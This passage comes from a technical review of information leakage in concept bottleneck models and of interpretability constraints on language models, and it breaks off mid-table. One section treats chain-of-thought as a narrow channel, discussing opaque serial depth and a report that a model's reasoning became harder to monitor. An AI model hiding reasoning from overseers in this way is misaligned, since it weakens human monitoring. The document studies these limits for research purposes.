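Makonnen and colleagues define leakage for the whole concept layer as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

The estimate is the difference in average loss between two classifiers, one trained to predict the answer from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the units together.

The measure of Makonnen and colleagues can disagree completely with the CTL. In the OR task with both concepts labelled, the true concepts determine y, so their measure is zero even if both units copy y. Conversely, suppose the answer is whether two coin flips differ, and neither flip is related to the named concepts. If one unit encodes the first flip in small variations of its value and another encodes the second, neither unit alone carries any information about the answer. The CTL and ICL are then zero, but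 the layer as a whole carries a full bit about the answer that the concepts lack. Their measure is thus better for testing whether information bypasses the list of concepts as a whole, and the CTL is better for testing whether a single unit represents the concept it is labelled with.

Most of their experiments used constructed concept predictions instead of trained encoders. They drew random input features, used some to generate the true concepts, and mixed others into both the constructed predictions and the answer. Across 30 settings, they reduced the number of features available for leakage and checked whether the leakage estimate fell. It usually did, most consistently when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. Random forests were the least reliable and often gave negative estimates. The estimate can be negative because, like the one McAllester and Stratos proposed, it is a difference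 between two losses and can err in either direction.

The results support using the measure to follow a trend, but they do not show that its values in bits are accurate, because the experimenters did not compare them with known values. In one preliminary run with trained soft models, the estimate fell as λ rose, as expected, but the input data were still synthetic.

### Low leakage in units that the answer bypasses

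Researchers can rarely tell whether the list of concepts for a real data set is complete. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, therefore built a benchmark from pictures of fictional robots, in which a known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. One set of concepts matches the rule. Another imitates what annotators might write down after seeing a limited sample. It replaces "pointy or flat feet" with six specific foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots have a foot shape outside those six.

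With the matching concepts, correct interventions raised the standard model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, above an ordinary network's 88%. With the annotators' concepts, they raised it from 77.6% to only 85.7%, because they could not give the head information missing from the annotators' list, such as whether an unlisted foot was pointy.

An embedding model could have passed this information around the concepts, and its vectors did contain it. A probe trained on robots with unlisted feet recovered whether the feet were pointy with at least 99% accuracy. Probes trained on the listed shapes were between 30% and 90% accurate on the same robots, depending on the training run. Like these probes, the head had learned only from listed shapes, and it made little use of the information, so leakage in the vectors did not guarantee a better answer.

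Skirzyński and colleagues also devised a direct test of whether an answer depends on more than the stated concept values. They replaced each of the model's concept predictions with the same prediction rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model says are present, so a loss of accuracy shows that the model was relying on something else. The table gives the results for the annotators' concepts, next to the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues. The change in accuracy covers the robots selected for intervention and is averaged over ten training runs, while the leakage scores come from a single run.

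| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The probabilistic model represents each concept by a distribution over vectors. The energy-based model learns a score for how well an image, a set of concepts and an answer fit together. It has by far the lowest leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the image until somebody intervenes, and from the concepts afterwards. Until then, the answer does not depend on the concept units, so they don't need to carry extra information. A person who read them would learn something true about the robot, but not how the model reached its answer.

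The standard model's CTL is about 30 times as high, but rounding its predictions changed nothing, which suggests that its head doesn't use the extra information. A low leakage score is therefore evidence of transparency only if we know that the answer comes from the scored units.

When software chose or labelled the concepts, a version of the standard model made for automatic labels lost 5 to 11 percentage points of accuracy in the rounding test, and the energy-based model lost 40 to 45. The other two models lost less than they had with the annotators' concepts. Replacing predicted concepts with their true values also lowered the accuracy of all four models, mostly by a similar amount. A check on photographs of 25 bird species, with one training run, showed that accuracy can be misleading. A model with automatically labelled concepts identified 84.8% of the birds, but only 44.5% after someone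 corrected every concept. A model trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6% after the same correction.

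## Can the extra information be removed, and at what cost?

In information bottleneck terms, a unit that predicts its concept is sufficient for that concept but need not be minimal. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega point out that a unit could encode the entire input and still predict its concept. They therefore penalize any information the unit carries beyond its concept.

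### From conditional information to a squared error

Write Z for the unit's value, C for the true value of its concept and X for the input. The quantity to remove is I(Z;X|C), the information that the unit gives about the input to someone who already knows the concept. It is zero only if images with the same concept value all produce the same distribution of unit values. By definition,

$$I(Z;X \mid C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z \mid x)}{p(z \mid c)}\right].$$

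The encoder supplies p(z|x), but p(z|c) is an average over all images that share a concept value, which is hard to compute. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a simple stand-in, q(z|c). Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm gives

$$I(Z;X \mid C) = \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}[\,p(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z \mid c)\,] - \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}[\,p(z \mid c)\,\|\,q(z \mid c)\,].$$

The last term subtracts something that is never negative, so the first term alone is an upper bound, and training can minimise that instead. Now let the encoder output a mean f(x) and add Gaussian noise of variance σ², and let q be a bell curve of the same width centred on a target g(c). The divergence between two such curves depends only on the distance between their centres:

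$$D_{KL} = \frac{(f(x) - g(c))^2}{2\sigma^2}\ \text{nats}.$$

For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls each unit towards a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, with σ set to 1. Training adds this penalty, weighted by γ, to the usual losses on the answer and the concepts.

The noise is as important as the pull toward the target, because without it a unit can leak extra information through tiny differences in its output. Noise of size 1 would drown these out, so extra information has to shift the unit's mean noticeably, which raises the penalty. If the mean's average squared distance from the target is D, the unit can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + D) bits beyond its concept. For D = 0.1 that is only 0.07 bits, but 112 units at this limit could together carry 7.7 bits, enough to identify one of 200 bird species.

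A stronger penalty can remove all the extra information and bring D down to zero only if the image determines the concept. If the image leaves some doubt, the mean that minimises the squared error is 3(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the concept given that image. It is 1.8 when p = 0.8 and 0.6 when p = 0.6. The unit's mean therefore encodes a probability, and Mahinpei and colleagues showed with their detectors for 4s and 5s that such probabilities carry other information.

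### What the penalty removed

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld the labels of some factors that affect the answer. Like Makonnen and colleagues, they compared the losses of two classifiers, one given only the true concepts and the other also given the units, but their classifiers predicted a withheld factor instead of the answer. The difference in loss, divided by the factor's entropy, gives the share of uncertainty about the factor that the units remove.

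MPI3D and Shapes3D contain synthetic images, and the task is to predict an object's shape. The withheld factors are the object's horizontal position in MPI3D and the floor and wall colours in Shapes3D. For CIFAR-10, the concepts are 64 of 143 attributes that a language model proposed and an image-and-text model labelled. The other two datasets contain photographs of birds and other animals, with some human-labelled attributes withheld. All figures in the table are percentages, and "weak" and "strong" mean the lowest and highest of three penalty weights.

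| Data | Concept accuracy, strong | Uncertainty removed: standard / weak / strong | Task accuracy: standard / weak / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100 | 28.1 / 10.7 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 92.7 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 100 | 18.1 / 2.5 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8 | 18.5 / 18.0 / 17.6 | 73.8 / 72.4 / 70.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 95.8 | 3.8 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 77.6 / 78.3 / 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 97.6 | 1.4 / 1.0 / 0.7 | 91.1 / 90.6 / 88.7 |

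The strong penalty removed all measurable leakage from the synthetic sets, half of it from the animals, about 37% from the birds and only 5% from CIFAR-10. The data sets fall in the same order by concept accuracy, which would be expected if uncertainty about the concepts limits what the penalty can remove. The penalty's weight also differed between data sets. It was 5 on the synthetic sets, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on the photographs of birds and animals. But the weight alone cannot explain the order, because CIFAR-10 had a higher weight than the birds and animals and a smaller reduction. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that removal depends on the power of the encoder. For birds and animals, the reductions are not much larger than the variation between training runs.

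Accuracy on MPI3D fell from 99.9% to 24.9% because of how the experimenters built the task. They kept only images in which the concepts and the withheld position together determine the shape, but the concepts alone predict it poorly. Two other designs, which limit what passes from the concept units to the head, each reached 24.2%. The remaining 75 percentage points of the standard model's accuracy therefore came from leakage. More generally, giving the head only the true concepts raises the lowest possible loss on the answer by I(X;Y|C), which is also the most that a model can gain by leaking.

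The Shapes3D results show that leakage can have a large effect even when its score is small. With the weak penalty, the units removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours, yet the model still named every shape correctly. At the middle setting, they removed 0.2% and accuracy fell to 32.2%. This is probably because the score measures information about the colours, while the head predicts only the shape. A layer that leaks the shape gives the head nearly the whole answer but barely raises the score, because it reveals little about the colours.

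Almudévar and colleagues also withheld factors with no bearing on the answer: vertical position in MPI3D and orientation in Shapes3D. The standard model's units reduced uncertainty about these factors by 7.4% and 20.6% respectively, while the penalised units did not reduce it at any setting. On Shapes3D, the weak penalty removed this information without any loss of accuracy.

### Do interventions work better afterwards?

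Almudévar and colleagues corrected a growing share of the concepts on CIFAR-10 and on datasets of birds and animals, starting with those the model was least confident about. The standard model's error sometimes rose when they corrected several concepts. Models with a weak or medium penalty improved the most, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. A stronger penalty helped mainly when they corrected many concepts. On the animal dataset, where every model leaked little information, the methods hardly differed. On the two synthetic datasets, corrections changed little because the concepts carry so little information about the shape.

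Part of the advantage may come from the values used in interventions. In the standard model, a unit's output before the sigmoid has no natural value for "certainly present", because the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity. Interventions therefore usually set the unit to the 95th percentile of its outputs for "present" and the 5th for "absent". In the penalised model, training pulls the unit's output towards 3 or −3, so interventions use values close to those the head was trained on. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of cleaner units from the effect of better intervention values.

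### A penalty that appeared to cost nothing

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) added a similar penalty to seven kinds of concept model and report, in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, that it both reduces leakage and raises accuracy. For a soft, jointly trained model, accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7% on the birds and from 79.7% to between 85% and 86% on aPY, a varied set of photographs. The same model's Oracle Impurity Score, the older measure of leakage between concepts, fell from 4.69 to about 2.0 on the birds. Results on the animals changed little, and two of the seven kinds of model did slightly worse with either version of the penalty.

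Galliamov and colleagues penalise all the information that the concept layer has about the input. For a single unit, this is the sum of I(C;Z), which the unit should carry, and I(Z;X|C), the only part that Almudévar and colleagues penalise. The losses on the concepts and the answer are supposed to protect useful information, but they also protect leaked information about the answer. Suppose that a unit can carry one extra bit, which supplies a full bit about the answer that the concepts lack. At the weight of 0.5 that Galliamov and colleagues chose, carrying it adds 0.5 to the penalty and reduces the loss on the answer by 1, so training should keep it. If the bit is irrelevant to the answer, it adds to the penalty without reducing the loss, so training should remove it. At the weight of 5 that Almudévar and colleagues used on the synthetic images, training should remove even the bit that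 helps with the answer, because it adds 5 to the penalty and reduces the loss by only 1.

The concept lists also differ. Galliamov and colleagues used all 112 of the usual bird concepts, whose true values are enough to identify the species. With such a list, I(X;Y|C) is close to zero, so excluding everything else need not reduce accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues kept 12 of 27 groups of bird attributes and deliberately made the concepts in their synthetic tasks inadequate. When Galliamov and colleagues deleted the most predictive half of the bird concepts, the penalty reduced the impurity score by less than a fifth, from 16.29 to about 13.3, compared with more than half for the complete list. The score also doesn't cover anything outside the concept list, which is what Almudévar and colleagues set out to measure.

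The penalty on information probably did not cause the gain in accuracy. On the birds, changing its weight from 0.10 to 0.90 left accuracy between 72.2% and 72.9%. Unlike the standard models, the penalised ones also have a layer that adds random noise to the concept units, which may improve accuracy by itself. The lowest weight tested was 0.10, so no model had the noise without the penalty. In one of the two versions, the derivation replaces the penalised information with bounds until it drops out of the loss, leaving a smaller weight on the concept loss and a reward for more noise. Training time also mattered more than the penalty. With 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, the standard model reached 79.5%.

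In Galliamov and colleagues' own information planes, the standard concept models carried less information about the input than their penalised versions, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the proposed explanation. Galliamov and colleagues conclude that standard models compress too much and discard useful features, while the penalised ones compress selectively. That may be true, but the penalised models' lower leakage scores cannot then be due to carrying less information about the input. For an embedding model, the penalty did reduce this information as intended.

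### The case for keeping some leakage

If the list of concepts is incomplete, an accurate model needs information from outside the list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues that the usual aim of eliminating leakage is misguided. Concepts are expensive to label and hard to choose in advance, and models that use software-generated lists also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. When the list is incomplete, a model that leaks nothing must perform badly, and its concepts still only partly explain the task.

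The article's definition of leakage between concepts needs care. A unit Ĉᵢ leaks information about another concept Cⱼ if

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j), \qquad i \neq j.$$

At least one copy of the article prints the condition as I(Ĉᵢ;Cᵢ) > I(Cᵢ;Cᵢ), with the index i throughout. No unit could meet that condition, because I(Cᵢ;Cᵢ) is the concept's entire entropy. The accompanying figure refers to a separate concept Cⱼ, so this is evidently a misprint.

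Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation can be divided into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. With R for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i for everything except concept i, the parts must satisfy two conditions:

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C), \qquad I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i,\hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

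The first condition requires the remainders to supply everything about the answer that the concepts lack. The second requires the part that an intervention changes to contribute as much to the answer as the true concept would. To encourage this, training includes an extra loss, which is the error on the answer after someone sets every concept to its true value and leaves the remainders unchanged.

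The experiments used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. The main example compares a hybrid model, which has 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled units, with an independently trained model that has only the concepts.

| Measure | Hybrid with the extra loss | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy, % | 73.3 | 47.6 |
| Concept AUC, % | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| Average overlap with the independent model's five largest weights per species | 4.31 | 4.45 (between two runs) |

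The hybrid also became more accurate as the experimenter corrected more concepts. Without the extra loss, large hybrids and some other leaky designs hardly responded to corrections, and the overlap in weights was only 2.01. Leakage alone therefore does not prevent useful interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that critics who call leaky models less interpretable rarely define interpretability, and that by the usual measures the hybrid does at least as well as the independent model.

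The results for accuracy and corrections are convincing, but the comparison of weights is less so because it covers only the five largest weights for each species. If all units vary equally and independently, 500 weights of size 0.1 contribute as much variance to a species' score as five weights of size 1. The five largest weights could then all belong to concepts even if half of the variation came from unlabelled units. In any case, something outside the concepts must account for the hybrid's lead of 26 percentage points.

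The definition of benign leakage also admits a code that misleads people. Suppose the answer is the pair of coins (A, B), only A has a label, the concept part holds A, and the remainder holds A XOR B. Both conditions hold exactly, because the remainder supplies the missing bit about the answer once A is known, and the concept part contributes one bit, as the true concept does. Even a linear head can identify the answer, because each of the four possible pairs has its own corner of a square. But if a person flips A to test a hypothetical, the head's answer for B flips too. The extra loss does not discourage this code, because training sets concepts only to their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga expects networks to prefer simpler codes, which is plausible, but experiments that only correct concepts can't establish it.

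Correcting a model and predicting what it will do are different uses. A doctor who wants the best diagnosis may reasonably prefer the hybrid, but an auditor who must establish that a decision depended only on the listed concepts needs the independent model or something like it, even if it is less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can let a model exploit accidental correlations, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to solve it.

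The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. In the hybrid, much of the extra information can travel through the 500 unlabelled units, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts as a form of leakage. If leakage means extra information in a concept unit, the hybrid could have none. Almudévar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for future work, with an unlabelled variable for what the task needs beyond the concepts. The AUC of the hybrid's 22 concept units doesn't show whether they are free of extra information, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that an added unlabelled unit did not reliably capture a missing concept. Combining the extra loss with the penalty on I(Z;X|C) would be a natural test.

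### An information plane for a tumour classifier

In *ConceptM3oE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and concepts. Their model assigns images of brain tumours to four classes through ten concepts, such as dead tissue or the presence of a particular protein. Each concept has a readable probability and a vector of 16 numbers, and the head receives the vectors. Each vector includes a residual term, which the network computes freely from its earlier layers.

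For their information plane, Wang and colleagues estimated that the concept vectors carried 12.3 to 14.2 nats of information about the class, compared with 11.6 nats in a similar network without concepts. They concluded that the concept layer loses almost no information and mainly reorganises it along interpretable axes.

These values are impossible, because a label with four classes has an entropy of at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The estimator fits one bell curve to all the data and one to each class, then subtracts the average entropy of the class curves from that of the overall curve. If the classes form separate clusters, a single bell curve greatly overstates the overall entropy. For two equally common classes with a spread of 1 and centres 20 apart, the method gives 2.3 nats in one dimension, although the true value cannot exceed 0.69. Wang and colleagues applied the method in up to 20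 dimensions, to about 200 examples pooled from ten separately trained networks. The result reflects the distance between classes relative to their spread, not how much information about them the layer preserves.

The path of the concept vectors rises in the plot partly because of how Wang and colleagues processed the data. They cut off every path shortly after its peak, except that of the comparison model that passes on only concept probabilities. For the concept vectors, they kept only points where both coordinates had risen. The horizontal coordinate is an entropy, so it also rises with the scale of the activations.

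A better estimator of mutual information would not support the claim about reorganisation, because reversible re-coding leaves mutual information unchanged. Wang and colleagues also prove that adding concepts to a representation cannot reduce its information about the class. Their proof covers representations that still include the original features, but the head receives only the concept vectors.

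The classification results are more informative. Wang and colleagues used macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights each class equally. The two-level version of the model, in which tissue features help predict the protein markers, scored 74.7% when the head received vectors and 36.8% when it received only the concept probabilities. Most of the model's performance therefore seems to depend on information that a person reading the probabilities would not see. In a separate comparison, removing the residual term lowered this version's score from 76.9% to 73.6% but raised the score of a version with tissue features alone. Both changes were smaller than the variation between test splits. The vectors can carry extra information even without the residual.

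An independent neuropathologist reviewed one correctly classified slide from each class. For a high-grade tumour, five of the model's six leading concepts matched the expected findings. For an ependymoma, a tumour that pathologists identify largely by its shape and growth pattern, the neuropathologist found the six concepts reasonable but not enough to justify the diagnosis.

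## What is known for language models?

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. For each token, a standard transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Because layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, it works as a skip connection through the whole network.

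Researchers have tried several architectural constraints in language models. They have mostly judged these constraints by whether people can understand the result, and have rarely measured information.

### Keeping most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit could then read from and write to only a few entries of the hidden state, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many entries.

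Limiting the number of weights a layer uses need not reduce the information it passes on. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million possible weights, but copying each input to a different output uses only 1,000 of them and preserves all the information. A typical rotation of the inputs also preserves all the information but uses nearly all of the million weights, so a limit can rule out the rotation while still allowing the copy.

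To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that still does the task when everything else is frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code about equally well. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

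A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so they also chose three that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value.

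Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in the full model and in dense models of similar ability. Transparency requires the ability to make such predictions, and knowing the circuit's size alone would not have made this one possible.

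At a fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, and they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones. To get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps between the two sets of hidden states. When they changed the sparse model's entry for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second attempt, on a different task, had a weaker effect.

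Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and shrank its circuits, whose size was their measure of readability. They note that specifying which weights are nonzero takes more bits in the wider model, because there are more possible positions. By this count, at least, the more readable model has the longer description. Circuit size does not measure how much information a layer carries about its input.

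*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It covers one of the sparse models trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and another dense model for comparison. Most weights in a sparse model are zero and need no explanation. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models.

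### Replacing activations with codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, restricted activations instead of weights. They gave parts of the network a codebook of C vectors, usually 10,000, which training adjusts. When such a part produces an activation vector a, the network finds the k codes that point most nearly in the same direction and passes on their sum:

$$a \;\longmapsto\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i, \qquad |S| = k.$$

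Only the choice of codes is passed on, so the number of bits transmitted is at most log₂ of the number of ways to choose k codes out of C. With 10,000 codes, the limit is 14 bits for one code, 91 for eight and 804 for 100, compared with a nominal 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers.

Tamkin and colleagues calculated these ceilings but did not measure how close the network came to them. The ceilings also apply only to what one attention head or MLP adds to the hidden state. The hidden state itself bypasses the codebook, so it is not restricted.

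Tamkin and colleagues could have measured how much information the codes carry about the text, at least for their smallest model. When a codebook picks one code at a time, that information equals the entropy of the codes. By the sampling rule that Nothnagel and Geiger applied to binary layers, 10,000 codes need about 570,000 examples. The evaluation set had 1.3 million tokens, although tokens from the same sequence are not independent. Tamkin and colleagues did count the codes in use, and found that the first MLP used only 11 of its 10,000, so it carried at most 3.5 bits per token.

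The next table shows how much codebooks reduce the performance of a larger model trained on Wikipedia articles. The ceiling for k = 64 follows from the same formula.

| Model | Ceiling per codebook, bits | Next tokens predicted correctly, % |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights, no codebooks | | 50.5 |
| Attention codebooks, k = 64 | 555 | 48.4 |
| Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 91 | 46.7 |
| MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 804 | 42.5 |
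| 160 million weights, no codebooks | | 46.8 |

Tamkin and colleagues chose the version with k = 8 for their study of readability. Its codebooks lowered accuracy about as much as replacing the model with one less than half its size would. The MLP codebooks had the highest ceiling and the lowest accuracy, so the ceiling of a single codebook is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. One reason is that every attention head has its own codebook.

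The best evidence of readability comes from an artificial language generated by a process that moves between 100 states, each written as two digits and each with ten permitted successors. Codes that stood for a single state identified it with 97.1% precision on average, compared with 70.5% for the best ordinary unit at the same recall. Other codes stood for a state together with the digit after it. There are 686 such combinations and only 128 units in a layer, so the network must have stored them in superposition. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state.

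However, this model could use only one code at a time from each codebook, and it generated permitted moves 63.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% without codebooks. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the figure to 95.8%, but the codes that people examined came from the one-code model.

In later layers, more of the codes stood for several states, and states that shared a code had similar probabilities for the next token. The best summary under the information bottleneck objective merges inputs in the same way. Most codes went unused, so a shortage of codes did not force the merging. The merged codes are probably harder to name, because their states have little in common except the tokens that tend to follow them.

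On real text, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for topics. When they activated the codes for football throughout, 95% of the generated texts mentioned football, up from 7.5%. The codes also detected simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30% higher precision on average than ordinary units. But this comparison favours the codes, because the researchers had selected ones that already appeared to follow simple patterns.

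### A layer of named concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, applied concept bottleneck models to text. For classification, they asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for each class, producing between 208 and 476 per data set. Another program scored how closely each training text matched each concept, and these scores became the targets for the concept units. A linear head then computed the class from the units. The model classified news stories with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary model, and was also within about half a percentage point of the ordinary model on the other three data sets.

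This accuracy depended on a correction to the concept targets that makes the units less trustworthy. Without it, accuracy on the news stories was 90.1%. The correction sets a concept's target to zero whenever ChatGPT proposed the concept for a class other than the text's true class. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a favourable review that complains about the prices gets a zero. A unit that matches its targets perfectly is then above zero only for negative reviews, so it reveals the class through leakage that comes from the training labels themselves.

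People recruited online rated how well each unit's concept described the texts that activated that unit most. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for an earlier design. This test cannot reveal the problem, because the favourable reviews that mention high prices never appear among those texts.

An intervention provides a better check. When Sun and colleagues switched off the unit for "overpriced", the classification of 2,726 restaurant and shop reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about prices and found no clear price complaint in the other 21%. It may have missed some complaints, but the result is also consistent with the unit carrying information beyond its concept.

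Generating text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything that determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore placed an unlabelled layer beside the concept units and let both feed the output. The output can then depend on the unlabelled layer alone. To prevent this, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, and trained the layer to make the classifier fail.

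They then set one concept unit high and the others to zero, and checked whether the generated text belonged to the chosen category. With 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, the text matched the category 76% of the time, compared with 21% without the extra training. The gain was smaller on the other data sets but always substantial. In some cases the text was less fluent. On the restaurant and shop reviews, its surprisal under another language model was about one bit per token higher than that of text from an ordinary fine-tuned model.

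The extra training removes only information that a linear classifier can use. The unlabelled units could still hold the concept in a code like (A, A XOR B), from which a linear classifier cannot recover B. Sun and colleagues did not test a more powerful classifier or estimate mutual information. The better response to interventions shows that the output relies more on the concept units, but does not show that the unlabelled units have lost the concept.

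### Written reasoning as a narrow channel

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, far below the 32,768-bit limit for a hidden state of 2,048 16-bit numbers. Ordinary text carries even less. The 410-million-weight model's loss on Wikipedia articles corresponds to about 3.5 bits per token.

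This channel limits only some of the computation. While the model processes a token, attention in each layer also reads the hidden states of earlier tokens at the same depth. A result from layer 10 at one token can therefore reach layer 11 at any later token without appearing in the text. But no connection runs from a higher layer to a lower one, so a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layers only if the model writes it as a token.

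Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step needs the result of the previous one, and a layer can do one step. A model with 40 layers must then write down an intermediate result at least twice. If the 100 steps were independent, the model wouldn't need to write down any intermediate results, since it could do many steps in parallel.

The restriction is thus on the number of consecutive steps, which mutual information does not measure. The hidden states are all functions of the text so far, so they contain no information beyond it. If the model always writes its most likely token, that token adds no information either, but it is still useful because later layers do not have to repeat the computation that produced it.

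Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much serial computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. They break the computation into simple operations on one or two values, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n consecutive operations, rounded up. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through these operations that does not pass through anything a person can interpret, such as a written token. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Nobody knows how to find that circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds.

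For a transformer with L layers, hidden states of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to

$$L\,(\log T + \log D).$$

Making the text longer therefore hardly matters. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper limit is 4,490 with 1 billion weights and 11,662 with 27 billion. Some proposed designs instead feed the final hidden state back in as the next input, so that the model reasons without writing. If nobody can interpret those states, 1,000 such steps make the computation roughly 1,000 times as deep. If a model can store hidden states in memory that persists between queries, the depth has no limit in terms of L, D and T.

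These figures depend on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises a passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. The model's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people cannot interpret the information passed between rounds, and 1.1 times if they can.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for settling such cases before training starts. An intermediate output counts as interpretable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if nobody has since added outputs without a meaning people understand or changed the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data.

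The rule excludes designs that reason in newly invented tokens. Adding 10,000 of these to a vocabulary of 100,000 raises the ceiling only from 16.6 to 16.7 bits per token, so the channel is almost as narrow as before, but nobody knows what the new tokens mean. A narrow channel is therefore not enough to make a chain of thought readable. People can read one because the model learned to write from human text.

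Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in models with published weights, mostly in line with the number of layers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of its current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The two statements are compatible because depth limits how much reasoning a model could do without writing, but not how much it does or how clearly it writes. Sheffield and colleagues' rule deliberately ignores most training after the initial imitation, even if that training makes the text illegible.

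### Why can removing layers help?

Deleting whole layers from a trained language model can make it more accurate. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) studied a method that repeatedly deletes the layer whose removal most improves accuracy on validation questions, until no deletion helps. They applied it to a model with 8 billion weights that they had fine-tuned on mathematics. On problems like those in its training, no deletion helped. On exam questions from the MMLU collection, removing layers raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%.

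Sharma and colleagues tested whether the deleted layers had been losing information about the answer, and rejected that explanation. They trained a classifier on each layer to predict the answer, and used its success to estimate the layer's information. Some results fitted the explanation. The estimate dropped sharply at several layers, and deleting the layers chosen by the method consistently raised it at the next layer. But the method also deleted layers that had increased the estimate. The paper describes these patterns without giving figures.

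Because these studies used trained classifiers, they tested usable information, not mutual information. A layer may also make the answer easier for a new classifier to extract but harder for the model's own later layers, which have already learned to use it in a certain form.

The researchers attribute the benefit of deleting layers to changes in the distances between hidden states. Unfamiliar inputs produce distances that differ from those in training, and some layers amplify the difference. In small models trained to continue linear functions, deleting layers reduced the distances when they were too large, and increased them when the researchers swapped the ranges used for training and testing. Both changes moved the distances towards those for familiar inputs, so the benefit does not come simply from smaller activations.

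Another of their experiments is more direct evidence against the information explanation, although they present it as evidence for the geometric one. They fitted a matrix to approximate the effect of layer 23 in the mathematics model, then inserted the matrix's inverse after that layer to undo the effect.

| Change at layer 23 | Accuracy on high-school mathematics questions, % |
|---|---|
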